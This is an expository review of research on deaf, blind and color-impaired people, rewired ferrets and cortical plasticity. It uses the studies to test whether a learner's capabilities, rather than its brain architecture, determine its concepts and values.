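The usual test is a false-belief task, which an experimenter acts out with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne then moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The child knows the marble is in the box and has to set this knowledge aside to answer "in the basket." The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child followed the story. Most hearing children pass at four or five.

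In 1995 Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of this task to 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children. The children were ten and a half on average and had normal nonverbal intelligence, yet only 35% passed both versions, according to a review by Meristo and Surian (2025), *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*. Two of the 26 had deaf parents who signed, and both did well.

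Peterson and Siegal followed this up in 1999 with 59 deaf children and two more tasks. In one, the child found pencils in a candy box and had to say what a friend who had not looked inside would expect. In the other, a mother doll went out to find a ribbon to match her daughter's dress, the daughter changed dresses while her mother was out, and the child had to say which ribbon the mother would bring.

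| Group | Children | Average age | Tasks passed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late signers | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf children who used speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did reliably worse than each of the other groups, including hearing children half their age. The other three groups did not reliably differ from one another. The children who used speech had milder hearing losses, so they had probably followed more of their families' talk.

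Teachers also rated the deaf children's language from 1 to 5, and the three deaf groups got similar ratings. If the ratings are right, the late signers had caught up in language but still understood false beliefs less well. That would fit the earlier point that the relevant capabilities are the ones a learner had while learning. But a five-point scale is crude, and the late signers may have had weaknesses their teachers didn't notice.

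According to Meristo and Surian, later studies of children who grew up with skilled signers, including one by Schick and colleagues in 2007, confirmed the pattern. But a study of 61 deaf children in Estonia and Sweden found a more complicated one. At schools that taught in both sign and speech, native signers scored 82% on a set of eight tasks, the same as hearing children, while late signers scored 56% in Estonia and 62% in Sweden. Native signers at schools that taught through speech and lipreading scored only 56%. The study had just 11 native signers at the first kind of school and 13 at the second, and their families may have differed in other ways. Still, signing at home may not be enough for a child who can't follow much of what people say at school.

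Late signers might understand beliefs but misunderstand the wording of the questions. Woolfe, Want and Siegal therefore used pictures in *Signposts to Development*. In one item, the child sees a boy fishing, discovers that he has hooked a boot, and then chooses a picture for his thought bubble. The correct choice is a fish. Late signers still lagged in two studies, with 100 and 39 participants, even when the researchers accounted for grammar, spatial ability and executive function (the control of attention and impulses).

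Grammar may be one reason language matters so much. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, point out that "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam baked nothing, while "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" cannot. Sentences of the first type let a speaker attribute a falsehood to someone else, which reasoning about a false belief also requires. Three-year-olds haven't mastered these sentences. If they hear that a woman said she found her slipper, but it was really a mouse, they answer "a mouse" when asked what she said she found.

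De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 hearing preschoolers at the beginning and end of a school year. By the end, understanding sentences that report what someone thinks or says was the main direct predictor of success on false-belief tasks. They also describe an earlier study in which deaf children who had learned through speech matched hearing children on executive function and in games of deception, but fell behind on false-belief tasks. A general mental delay would not explain that combination.

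### A new language in Nicaragua

Deaf Nicaraguans had no common sign language until the late 1970s, when a center for special education in Managua expanded and its pupils began to create one. Younger children learned it from them and made it much richer. The oldest signers are therefore adults who had only a rudimentary language as children.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, tested signers from both generations with picture stories. In one story, described in Scientific American, two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves it. The participant then picks the final picture, in which the returning boy looks either under the bed or in the new place. The older signers seldom used signs for mental states, such as "think" and "know," and did badly. Pyers and Senghas retested most participants two years later. Tager-Flusberg (2011),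 in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, reports that by then many of the older signers had picked up such signs from the younger ones and could pass.

Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language, "over and above social experience," drives the development of a mature theory of mind. The first round of tests supports this conclusion well, since these adults had decades of social experience and still failed. The improvement is harder to interpret, because people who spent time with the younger signers gained new social contact as well as new words.

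The age at which Nicaraguans learned to sign also seems to matter. Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 people aged 7 to 39. Ten of the 11 who had learned the language by age ten passed a thought-bubble task, compared with 4 of the 11 who had learned it later. When retelling a cartoon, even the late learners mentioned what characters felt or wanted, but they often left out that a character didn't know something or was being deceived.

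Gagne and Coppola studied four adults with no conventional language. These homesigners, aged 26 to 35, communicated with their hearing families through gestures they had invented. They had ordinary social lives and had watched other people for decades. Gagne and Coppola compared them with six of the original Nicaraguan signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling.

The homesigners could say which picture the experimenter saw on the far side of a card. They were about as good as the others at judging how an object looked from her seat. They also understood that a photograph can be out of date. The experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, laid the print face down and replaced the duck with a truck, and every homesigner knew the print would still show the duck.

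The false-belief test required hardly any language. Participants picked the best of three plates of cookies, the one with four, and discovered that its cookies were fake. A newcomer then came in, and participants earned money for correctly predicting which plate he would choose. Three of the six signers and four of the eight Spanish speakers predicted that the fake cookies would fool him too, but none of the homesigners did. One signer and three Spanish speakers passed a second test, which used a matchbox that held a key, but again no homesigner did.

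The homesigners always predicted that the newcomer would act on what the homesigners themselves knew to be true, so they weren't guessing. But four people are very few. Even if homesigners were just as capable as the hearing speakers, there would be about a one in seven chance that all four correct predictions on the cookie test came from the speakers. Some speakers also failed despite having a full language from birth, which is a problem for an explanation based on language alone. The test may partly measure something people learn at school. Five of the six signers had taken the same test ten years before and had not improved, so the gains Pyers and Senghas found with pictures may not carry over to other tests.

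### The first words children say

*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) looked for effects of hearing and language at a much earlier age. Parents used checklists to mark the words their child said or signed. The researchers matched each child in three groups with two others who had the same or nearly the same total vocabulary: 36 blind children with 72 sighted ones, 20 deaf children with cochlear implants with 40 hearing ones, and 36 deaf children who started American Sign Language late with 72 who had it from birth. They compared the matched children's use of visual words such as "blue," auditory words such as "loud," and abstract words such as "tomorrow."

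They reported the differences as odds, the chance that a child says a word divided by the chance that the child doesn't. Relative to their use of auditory words, blind children's odds of saying a visual word were about a seventh of sighted children's. The two groups did not reliably differ on auditory or abstract words.

The children with implants said fewer words of every type, with no particular shortage of auditory words. Hearing children's odds of saying a given word were about 14 times as high at the same age, and the gap was another 2.4 times as wide for abstract words. The children who started American Sign Language late did not reliably differ from those who had it from birth. Both groups produced fewer auditory signs than visual ones, but the auditory list included "radio" and "hearing aid," which few toddlers need.

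Campbell and colleagues then pooled the 112 children who had language from birth and the 56 who got it late. At a given age, the early group had 6.4 times the odds of producing a word, and late access affected abstract words no more than visual ones. They ran this exploratory analysis to look for an effect that the sign-language comparison alone had not found. Because the children were matched on vocabulary, those with late access were about a year older, so the gap mainly reflects the extra time they had needed to learn as many words.

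Campbell and colleagues suggest that children may delay learning words that are of little use to them. If so, a toddler's vocabulary partly reflects what the child finds worth talking about, and is closer to a measure of preference than a false-belief score is. But a checklist can't show whether a blind child who never says "blue" has no interest in the word or doesn't know it.

### When early language made no difference

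Meristo and Surian also describe a study that points the other way. Marschark and colleagues gave 94 deaf and 41 hearing college students harder problems, such as explaining sarcasm or working out what one character thinks another believes. The deaf students did worse on all of them. Among the deaf students, scores did not depend on implant use or how early they had learned to sign, and native signers did no better than the others. If early language were all that mattered, the native signers should have matched the hearing students.

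This study does not deserve much weight, for several reasons. Only nine of the students were native signers. The researchers kept the scores of students who had misunderstood the basic facts of a story, which happened more often among the deaf students on two of the three kinds of problem. Meristo and Surian think the test was probably given in writing, in which case it may have measured reading as much as theory of mind.

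The wider literature is mixed but leans toward the view that early language matters. *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 studies. Hearing people did better on theory of mind in 57 of the 88 studies that compared them with deaf people, and the other 31 found no difference or mixed results. Ten of those 31 had tested deaf people with deaf, signing parents. Forty studies compared deaf groups with each other, and 27 of them found that people with deaf parents or earlier access to language did better. But Martín and colleagues rated about half of all the studies as having a high risk of bias. Their count also doesn't show how many studies found that native signers lagged behind hearing people.

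### What a wrong answer means

People who fail a false-belief task may still understand a good deal about other minds. Meristo and Surian cite a study in which deaf children of hearing parents, aged 5 to 12, failed the standard tasks but could explain why a character with a false belief had acted as he did. A child with little practice in conversation might also take "Where will Sally look?" to mean where she ought to look. Gagne and Coppola suggest that deaf people, who often find that hearing people know things they have missed, may reasonably assume that a hearing person knows the cookies in the task are fake.

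Researchers can avoid asking questions by tracking where children look. Meristo and colleagues showed a cartoon to ten hearing toddlers and ten toddlers with hearing loss, all from hearing families and almost two years old on average. A cat chases a mouse through a forked tunnel and sees it hide in one of two boxes. The mouse switches boxes while the cat is away, and then the cat returns. All ten hearing toddlers looked first at the exit where the cat would wrongly expect the mouse, and none of the ten with hearing loss did. If the result holds, the difference appears before children can answer questions about beliefs. But other laboratories have often failed to replicate results from tests of this type, and a perfect split among only 20 toddlers needs repeating.

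### Language by eye and by ear

The most useful comparison for the screening-off claim is between native signers and hearing children. Native signers take in language by eye rather than by ear, and their brains differ from those of hearing children. Gagne and Coppola cite research that traces changes in the left temporal cortex to signing and changes in the right to the absence of sound. Yet in most of these studies, the two groups are about equally good at understanding beliefs.

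Early implants give deaf children a third route to language. In one study in Meristo and Surian's review, 60% of 25 children who had received implants at about age one passed a task like Sally's, as did 68% of 25 hearing children, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The study had no control questions, so some children may have passed by luck. Still, the results together support the claim as it applies to concepts. Once a child can converse, it seems to matter little which sense the child uses to do so. But all these children have human brains that are ready to learn language, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of architectures.

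Comparing native and late signers shows that early language matters, but it is a poor test of screening off because the groups can differ in more than one way. A child without language misses years of stories, explanations and arguments, and the child's brain may also develop differently. The causes of deafness can also differ. Deaf children of deaf parents have usually inherited their deafness, while some illnesses that deafen other children can also harm the brain. Meristo and Surian note that no study of theory of mind in deaf children has separated the effects of lost experience from those of the neural causes of deafness.

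Training studies suggest that missing experience accounts for much of the delay. Wellman and Peterson studied 43 deaf children of hearing parents, aged 5 to 13. Some of the children spent six weeks learning to use thought bubbles, and their average score on false-belief tasks rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while the others hardly improved. The training may have partly taught them how to take the test, but a delay caused by a lasting difference in the brain would not normally shrink that much in six weeks.

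### From understanding people to caring about them

None of these tests measured what deaf people want or whom they care about. A connection to moral judgment is plausible, since someone who can't tell that a person acted on a mistaken belief may blame them for unintended harm. The nearest evidence comes from stories in which a character unknowingly says something hurtful, such as criticizing a toy airplane in front of the person who gave it. The stories test whether a child recognizes that the remark is hurtful, which a child can do without minding it. In a Polish study that followed 270 deaf children for two years, the deaf children scored 0.61 out of 2 on such stories at seven and a half, compared with 0.82 for hearing children. At nine and a half, the deaf children scored 1.19 and the hearing children 1.41.

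*The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents* (Smit, Knoors and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on deaf teenagers' social and emotional lives. Deaf teenagers have higher rates of depression and more trouble with their peers than hearing teenagers, and one study also found more aggression and theft. Smit and colleagues found no study that tested whether a weaker theory of mind was responsible. Loneliness and frustration could cause the same problems in people who care about others as much as anyone does. Deaf young people with good language, whether signed or spoken, did not have substantially more difficulties than hearing young people.

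Meristo and Surian mention a later study that trained deaf adolescents in theory of mind. The training improved subjective ratings of their social and emotional functioning but not their scores on theory-of-mind tests, so the improvement may have had little to do with a better understanding of beliefs.

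## The same loss caused by the sense organ or by the brain

Native and late signers differ mainly in their early experience of language. Testing Randall's prediction about deafness requires another comparison, between people who have lost the same ability to the same degree, some through damage to the ear and others through damage to the brain. Researchers could make similar comparisons for sight and color vision.

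### Why blindness research leaves out brain damage

Most research on blind people doesn't allow this comparison, because researchers usually recruit only people whose blindness comes from the eye or the optic nerve. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, for example, reports on 21 adults blind from birth, all with damage in front of the point where the two optic nerves cross. The researchers also screened them for cognitive and neurological disabilities. The causes were also peripheral for the ten blind participants in *The effect of congenital blindness on resting-state functional connectivity revisited* and the 16 in *Visual Experience Determines the Use of External Reference Frames*.

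The researchers had a good reason for this rule, since they wanted to know what growing up without sight does to people, and brain damage could produce differences of its own. But the rule excludes one of the two groups needed to test for screening off.

According to *Deficits in Face Recognition and Consequent Quality-of-Life Factors*, cerebral visual impairment (poor vision caused by an injury or abnormality of the brain) is the leading single cause of visual impairment among children in rich countries. It may affect basic vision or more complex abilities such as recognizing faces. Under Chang and Merabet's (2024) working definition, it is not primarily a disorder of language, learning or social communication, although it can occur alongside one. In principle, some children with a cerebral impairment could therefore match children with an eye disease in everything but the cause.

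### Theory of mind in two groups of blind children

In *A New Look at Theory of Mind in Children*, Begeer, Dik and colleagues (2014) came close to the comparison Randall's claim requires, though they studied concepts rather than values. They gave theory-of-mind tasks designed for blind children to nine children whose blindness came from the eye and 22 whose blindness had neural causes. Only the group with neural causes lagged behind a group of 103 sighted children.

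Finding a detectable delay in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the cause of blindness matters. The group with no detectable delay had only nine children, so even a sizable delay could have gone undetected, and the two groups may not differ.

Other studies suggest that the result for the nine children may be right. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* (Molinaro, Micheletti and colleagues, 2020) reviews 100 studies. It explains that early researchers found blind children four to seven years behind in theory of mind, partly because many of the tests relied on sight. On an adapted test, 17 children with peripheral visual impairment did about as well as sighted children of the same age and sex. In another study, which used spoken tasks and also matched the children on verbal IQ, visually impaired and sighted children did equally well.

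The delay in the other 22 children may have come from deficits in abilities other than sight. Molinaro and colleagues point out that children with cerebral visual impairment may have low IQs, which are associated with lower scores on theory-of-mind tasks. Their language can also be delayed, whereas children with peripheral impairments usually develop normal grammar and intelligible speech on time.

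Verbal ability seems especially important. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that totally blind children aged 7 to 10 did worse than sighted children on false-belief tasks, but that the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. Among 166 visually impaired young people aged 7 to 19, verbal ability and age predicted how well they recognized tactless remarks, but remaining sight did not. A researcher who compared cerebral with ocular blindness without matching for verbal ability could easily mistake an effect of verbal ability for an effect of the cause of blindness.

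### Autism and interest in other people

Autism bears more directly on values than false-belief tasks do, because doctors diagnose it partly from a lack of interest in other people and from unusually narrow interests. Fazzi, Micheletti and colleagues (2019), in *Autism in Children With Cerebral and Peripheral Visual Impairment*, diagnosed it in 2.8% of 214 children with cerebral visual impairment and 8.4% of 59 with peripheral visual impairment. If brain damage made children less sociable independently of their vision loss, one would expect autism to be more common in the cerebral group.

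But these percentages come from about six children in one group and five in the other, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Blindness can also look like autism. A blind baby may turn its head away from a parent and seldom smile back, which the parent can mistake for a lack of interest. According to Molinaro and colleagues, a standard observation test classified 16.9% of the children with peripheral impairments as autistic, but a version modified for visually impaired children classified only 10% that way. No child with cerebral impairments changed diagnostic category under the modified version.

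In other studies, autism is more common among blind children when the brain is also affected. A Swedish study of children blind from birth or early infancy found autism in 70% of those with optic nerve hypoplasia (an underdeveloped optic nerve), 58% of those with retinopathy of prematurity, and 36% of those with Leber's congenital amaurosis, an inherited disease of the retina. Optic nerve hypoplasia often occurs with other brain abnormalities, and very premature birth can also injure the brain, so damage beyond the eye might explain the higher rates in these two groups.

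Children who have optic nerve hypoplasia in only one eye can usually see well with the other, so they help test whether poor sight alone explains the link with autism. *Neurodevelopmental impairments in children with septo-optic dysplasia spectrum conditions* describes a study that found autism in 5 of 21 children with the condition in both eyes and 2 of 21 with it in one. Both rates are above the 1–2% that Molinaro and colleagues give for sighted European children, which suggests that something other than poor sight contributes. But the lower rate is based on only two diagnoses, and the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

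Loss of sight may still contribute. Molinaro and colleagues cite two small studies of congenitally blind children. The autism rate was 23.5% among 17 children without additional impairments and 20.8% among 24 children without neurological damage. If those figures are roughly right, blindness can produce the behavior that leads to a diagnosis even when the brain appears healthy. Neither kind of study measured whether the children wanted company less or found it harder to start and keep up an exchange.

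### Pressing the eyes and gazing at lights

Many visually impaired children stimulate themselves in repetitive ways, and the kind of stimulation they seek does seem to differ with the cause of their visual loss. Molinaro and colleagues report that the children who press their eyes most intensely have retinal disorders, while children with cerebral impairments commonly stare at lights and flick their fingers in front of their eyes.

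This difference could come from the children's capabilities, even if the location of the damage doesn't affect their preferences. Pressing on the eyeball can produce a sensation of light by stimulating the retina and the pathways behind it. A child with a diseased retina and a healthy visual cortex may get flashes by pressing and very little from a lamp, while a child with working eyes and a damaged visual cortex may find it easier to see a lamp. Both children might like light and use whatever method gives it to them.

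Researchers have also proposed that damage to the nervous system causes such habits by disturbing dopamine and serotonin, chemicals that carry signals between neurons. Dopamine is important in learning from reward, so this explanation would involve the reinforcement signal, which Randall's claim holds constant. A researcher could choose between the explanations by offering both groups several sources of light and measuring how hard each child works to get them.

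Quality-of-life research, which may be closer to what children care about, has mostly not compared children whose visual impairment comes from the eye with those whose impairment comes from the brain. Ophthalmology Times' *Study reveals lower vision specific quality of life in children* (2024) describes lower scores among children with cerebral visual impairment than among typically developing children. *Quality of Life and Participation of Children With Visual Impairment* (Elsman, Koel and colleagues, 2021) compares children by the severity of their impairment. Neither comparison separates the effect of a damaged brain from the effect of seeing badly.

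### When the ear detects sound but the signal is disordered

Hearing research offers better-matched groups. In auditory neuropathy, the outer hair cells of the inner ear respond to sound, but the signal to the brain is weak or badly timed. In ordinary sensorineural hearing loss, the damage usually includes the outer hair cells. Doctors can tell the two conditions apart by checking for the faint echoes that healthy outer hair cells produce and by recording the brainstem's response to sound.

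The Australian LOCHI study followed children with hearing loss across the population. *Outcomes of early and late identified children at 3 years of age* reports that 451 children enrolled, 44 of them with auditory neuropathy. According to *Major findings of the LOCHI study on children* (2013), auditory neuropathy had no significant effect on outcomes at age three among children with the same hearing sensitivity. The outcomes included psychosocial development as well as speech and language.

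*Cochlear Implants Versus Hearing Aids in Children With Auditory Neuropathy Spectrum Disorder* explains that a child with auditory neuropathy may understand speech far less well than a pure-tone test would suggest. Such a test measures hearing sensitivity, the quietest sound a child can detect. Matching children on sensitivity could therefore leave those with neuropathy at a disadvantage. They still did about as well as the other children, which mildly supports the claim, although 44 children are too few to exclude a modest difference.

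Jafari, Fitzpatrick and colleagues matched the groups more closely in *Predictors of cochlear implant outcomes in pediatric auditory neuropathy* (2024). Using records, they paired each of 22 Canadian children who had auditory neuropathy and cochlear implants with two implanted children who had ordinary sensorineural loss. The matched children were similar in sex, age, age when the implant was switched on and years of use. Average scores on five speech recognition tests ranged from 88% to 96%, with no significant difference between the groups.

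With scores this close to the maximum, the tests had little room to show a difference. The groups were also small. Under the usual standards, a study with groups of 22 and 44 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(1/22 + 1/44) ≈ 0.73 standard deviations,

where a standard deviation is a measure of how much individuals typically vary. It would miss most smaller differences.

The groups might be alike because the implants stimulate the auditory nerve directly, bypassing faulty hair cells and the junctions between those cells and the nerve. Jafari and colleagues think that many of the 22 children had faults of this type. They note that children whose fault lies farther along the auditory pathway, nearly 30% of those with auditory neuropathy, benefit much less from an implant. The location of the damage matters a great deal for these children, apparently because it determines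 how well they can hear.

Even a perfect match would test the prediction only weakly. Auditory neuropathy usually affects the inner ear or the auditory nerve, so both conditions are peripheral. Jafari and colleagues also measured speech recognition, which is the capability, not a value that might depend on it. Their study suggests that children with different kinds of damage can reach the same capability. A researcher would need such children to study whether they come to want the same things.

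### Losing color in the retina or the cortex

Color vision can fail in the retina, where cone cells respond to different wavelengths, or in the regions of the cortex that process their signals. If only the ability to see color matters, people who lose it at the same age and to the same degree should end up with the same knowledge of color, whichever part failed.

No study seems to have compared the two groups on color knowledge or on the ability to imagine colors. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes patients with brain damage who can't perceive color normally but still know the colors of things, and others who see color normally but have lost that knowledge. Where the brain is injured can therefore affect what a person knows, even when color vision is equally good.

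Some of the patients who appear to know colors may only know which words go together. They could answer "green" when asked about grass because the two words often occur together. A better test would ask patients to compare the shades of two things that people rarely describe, or to imagine three fruits and pick the odd one out in color.

A researcher comparing the two groups would also have to match the age of onset. Complete color blindness caused by the retina is usually inherited, while the cortical kind typically follows an injury or stroke. People who lose color vision late in life can remember color and miss it.

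### Brain damage seldom removes one ability

Brain injuries that cause color loss often cause other impairments too. *Cerebral trauma-induced dyschromatopsia in the left hemifield* cites 83 cases, in which 88% of the patients had lost part of their field of vision, 72% couldn't recognize familiar faces, 43% had trouble finding their way around, and 20% had trouble reading. If such a patient stopped going to parties, the reason might be trouble recognizing faces rather than the loss of color.

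Cerebral visual impairment presents the same problem. *Visual and cognitive profiles in children with and without cerebral visual impairment* (Zihl et al., 2023) reports that about half of children with the condition have cognitive difficulties, especially with attention, memory or executive function. Many also have trouble moving. *Social Functioning in Children with Cerebral Palsy* gives estimates that 60–70% of children with cerebral palsy, a movement disorder caused by early brain damage, also have cerebral visual impairment.

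Children in the peripheral group may also have brain damage. Pring and Tadic describe "potentially complicated" eye disorders, which are part of a wider condition that can include damage to the central nervous system. Comparing children by the official cause of their blindness may therefore mean comparing children who have more brain damage with children who have less.

Deafness caused by damage to the cortex would be the most direct test of Randall's example, but it is extremely rare. In *Cortical Deafness in Children*, Cruz-Sanabria, Ragoni and colleagues found few childhood cases, all with extensive damage on both sides of the brain. Their own patient had a stroke around birth and also had cerebral palsy. *Preservation of Auditory P300-Like Potentials in Cortical Deafness* describes a 55-year-old woman who lost her hearing after two strokes. She could follow complex written instructions,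 but her speech was badly slurred and she made spelling and grammar errors when she wrote.

The man in *An unperceived acoustic stimulus decreases reaction time to visual information* is closer to a pure case. A ruptured artery left him completely deaf, although his ears and brainstem still responded to sound. He read and wrote normally, and his intellect was intact, but he had lost some of his senses of touch and balance. He reacted faster to things he saw when they came with a sound he couldn't hear. Someone whose inner ears had been destroyed presumably wouldn't react any faster. So two people who both report total deafness can differ in how sound affects their behavior.

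If children with cerebral blindness turned out to be less interested in other people, further losses like these could explain the difference, and the screening-off claim could still be true.

### What a fair match would require

To rule out that explanation, a researcher would have to measure each person's full range of abilities. For blindness, this would include sharpness of sight, field of vision and face recognition, as well as language, attention, memory and movement. The researcher would also need to know when each person lost each ability. Because brain damage can affect the circuits that respond to reward, the groups would also have to respond similarly to food, touch, praise and other rewards. None of the studies cited here matched people this fully.

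Jafari and colleagues matched their groups carefully, but the groups still differed. Of the children with auditory neuropathy, 59% had at least one additional disability, compared with 45% of the others, and 45% were born prematurely, compared with 25%. Each new requirement also makes suitable pairs harder to find. If half of all children with cerebral visual impairment have cognitive difficulties, a researcher who wanted children without them would have to exclude half the sample before matching on anything else. The remaining children might also have milder injuries or unusually devoted parents.

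None of these studies measured preferences by giving people a choice or testing what they would give up. The observations of eye pressing and light gazing come closest, but the researchers recorded the children's habits and did not test what they wanted. These studies therefore do not test Randall's prediction in its original form.

Vision would be more practical to test than hearing, because many children have cerebral visual impairment. A researcher could recruit teenagers who have had equally poor sight since infancy, some because of the eye and some because of the brain, and match them on their full profile of capabilities. The teenagers would then divide real time and money among activities such as music, company, sport, stories and helping a stranger. Repeating the choices a year later would help separate lasting values from passing moods.

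A third group of teenagers, with similar injuries and similar difficulties with movement or attention but normal sight, could show what brain damage does by itself. *Social Functioning in Children with Cerebral Palsy* uses part of this design by comparing children with cerebral palsy who have cerebral visual impairment with those who don't.

Randall said only that capabilities "largely" screen off architecture, so the researcher would also have to decide in advance the largest difference in choices to treat as negligible. The study would need about 2 × (2.8/0.3)² ≈ 175 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. If groups with the same abilities, histories and responses to reward reliably differed by more than the chosen limit, that would count against the claim. Data that ruled out a difference that large would support the claim, at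 least for the choices the study offered.

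## Rewired ferrets, blind people's visual cortex and lives with half a cortex

Sometimes an ability survives even though the tissue that normally supports it is missing or receives different signals. Such cases can test screening off more directly than brain injuries that take away several abilities at once. How much they can show depends on how different the architectures are, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

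### Sending signals from the eye to auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology rerouted signals from the eye to the auditory cortex in newborn ferrets. Signals from the eye and the ear normally reach the cortex through separate relays in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, and these routes are still developing when a ferret is born. The researchers cut off the usual input to the auditory relay, and nerve fibers growing from the eye entered it instead. They left the relay's connection to the auditory cortex intact, so that connection now carried signals from the eye.

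In normal visual cortex, many cells respond most strongly to lines at one particular tilt. Cells that prefer the same tilt form patches, and in some places patches for different tilts meet around a central point, forming a pinwheel. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked for this pattern by showing striped images to four rewired ferrets and three normal ones while recording small changes in how the cortex reflected light. The rewired auditory cortex had both patches and pinwheels, and its cells were about as selective for tilt as cells in normal visual cortex. In two ferrets without the surgery, visual patterns produced no detectable response in auditory cortex.

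Rewired cortex still differed from visual cortex. It had about 1.1 pinwheel centers per square millimeter, compared with 4.5, and its patches were larger and less regular. Sharma and colleagues also injected a tracer to find the cells connected to a given spot. These cells formed about 12 clusters in both rewired auditory cortex and normal visual cortex, but four in normal auditory cortex. The surgeons had not touched these connections within the cortex, so the signals from the eye had changed them.

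Tilt-selective cells don't show what a ferret perceives, so Sur's laboratory tested this with behavior (Bioprocess Online, 2000). Each ferret had one rewired hemisphere and one normal one, and could get a reward on one side after a light and on the other side after a sound. The ferrets learned this rule with lights that reached the normal hemisphere. The researchers then presented lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets went to the side for lights, whereas they should have gone to the side for sounds if they experienced all activity in auditory cortex as sound.

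*Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the normal visual relay in the rewired hemisphere made little difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex sharply reduced performance with lights but not with sounds. The rewired pathway could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less well than the normal visual pathway.

These ferrets told lights from sounds using tissue that normally processes sound, and they applied the same rule to lights whichever cortex they used. That supports the screening-off claim for perception, but it doesn't test preferences, because the ferrets could earn a reward on either side and the researchers tested only which signal the animal had noticed.

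### Reading and listening with visual cortex

Growing up blind also changes what the visual cortex responds to, without any surgery. In people born blind, reading Braille or listening to speech activates parts of it. *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals* (Urbaniak, Paczyńska and colleagues, 2025) notes that these responses grow stronger as language becomes more complex.

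A brain scan can't show whether this activity helps, so researchers have used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held near the head briefly disrupts the cortex beneath it. According to Makin and Krakauer, stimulating the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made in reading Braille, compared with discharging the coil into the air. In other experiments, stimulation there interfered with producing words and processing their meanings.

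Makin and Krakauer doubt that these experiments show the visual cortex contributes to reading Braille. The effects of stimulation can spread to other regions. Stimulating the visual cortex also disrupted reading more than stimulating the area that feels and moves the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were merely helping with touch. The first objection is harder to dismiss than the second, which is weaker if the visual cortex helps with words rather than with feeling the dots. A region that contributes to word recognition could easily matter as much to reading as the hand area does.

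If the visual cortex does contribute to language in blind people, they might have some extra capacity for it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that blind people understand unusually complex sentences better than sighted people do. The extra brain tissue could explain this, but so could practice, since blind listeners more often have to work out what someone means from the words alone.

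*Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* summarizes three earlier imaging studies of color words. Blindness changed responses in a lower part of the visual cortex, but responses toward the front of the temporal lobe were partly the same in blind and sighted people. Sighted people seem to encode the similarities between colors partly in visual cortex, whereas blind people rely on temporal regions involved in language and meaning. Both groups reason about color in much the same way, so this is a fairly good example of similar concepts using different brain tissue.

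The same study then tested words for living things. In the scanner, 21 blind and 22 sighted adults heard pairs of words, such as the names of two birds or two places, and rated how similar their meanings were. In both groups, part of the precuneus, a region toward the back of the brain's inner surface, responded more to animals than to places. The two groups' brains also responded similarly to verbs about light, such as "sparkle." The brain can evidently treat such words as a distinct category even if the person has never seen an animal or a sparkle.

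But the blind and sighted groups' ratings matched better for some categories than for others. The squared correlation between them was 0.87 for actions of the mouth, such as biting, but only 0.47 for mammals and 0.37 for birds. Blind and sighted people can therefore use the same brain region for animals and still differ in what they know about them. For color, the groups differ more in the tissue they use than in their general understanding, and for animals the reverse may be true, so the location of a concept in the brain is a poor guide to its content.

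### New functions or old ones

Makin and Krakauer argue that cortex can't take on entirely new work, even early in development, though the ferrets and the blind readers look like strong evidence that it can. They count a region as reorganized only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a typical brain, and thereby changes behavior. They think that in most apparent cases, connections that were already there have just grown stronger.

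They illustrate this with an experiment on mice. A mouse's cortex has a separate patch for each whisker, but some cells in each patch also respond to neighboring whiskers. Researchers destroyed the patch for one whisker and plucked the others, so the mouse had to rely on the whisker whose patch was gone. Nearby cells that already responded to that whisker began to respond more strongly, but no other cells began responding to it. A map showing only the whisker each cell responds to most strongly could make this look like one patch taking over from another.

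Experiments on deaf cats fit the same explanation. In one, three deaf cats located objects far out to the side better than three hearing cats did. When researchers temporarily cooled an auditory area that normally helps a cat locate sounds, the deaf cats lost this advantage, but the hearing cats' vision was unaffected. The area apparently still worked out where things were, but used sight instead of sound. In another study, cooling a visual area left both deaf and hearing cats unable to perform a visual task, so the auditory cortex could not replace basic visual processing.

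In 2025, researchers who had scanned people before and after arm amputations found that the brain's maps of the body had stayed stable. Amputation was once a standard example of reorganization, because the brain area for a lost finger seemed to switch to the neighboring fingers. According to an article in Healthcare in Europe, that area already carried information about the other fingers before the amputation, but the signal was weak and researchers had paid it little attention.

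Makin and Krakauer explain blind people's visual cortex in much the same way. Many "visual" regions also respond to touch or sound in sighted people. One region that responds to pictures of body parts also responds when sighted or blind people feel molds of hands. Sighted people who learn to read Braille by touch come to use the region that handles printed words.

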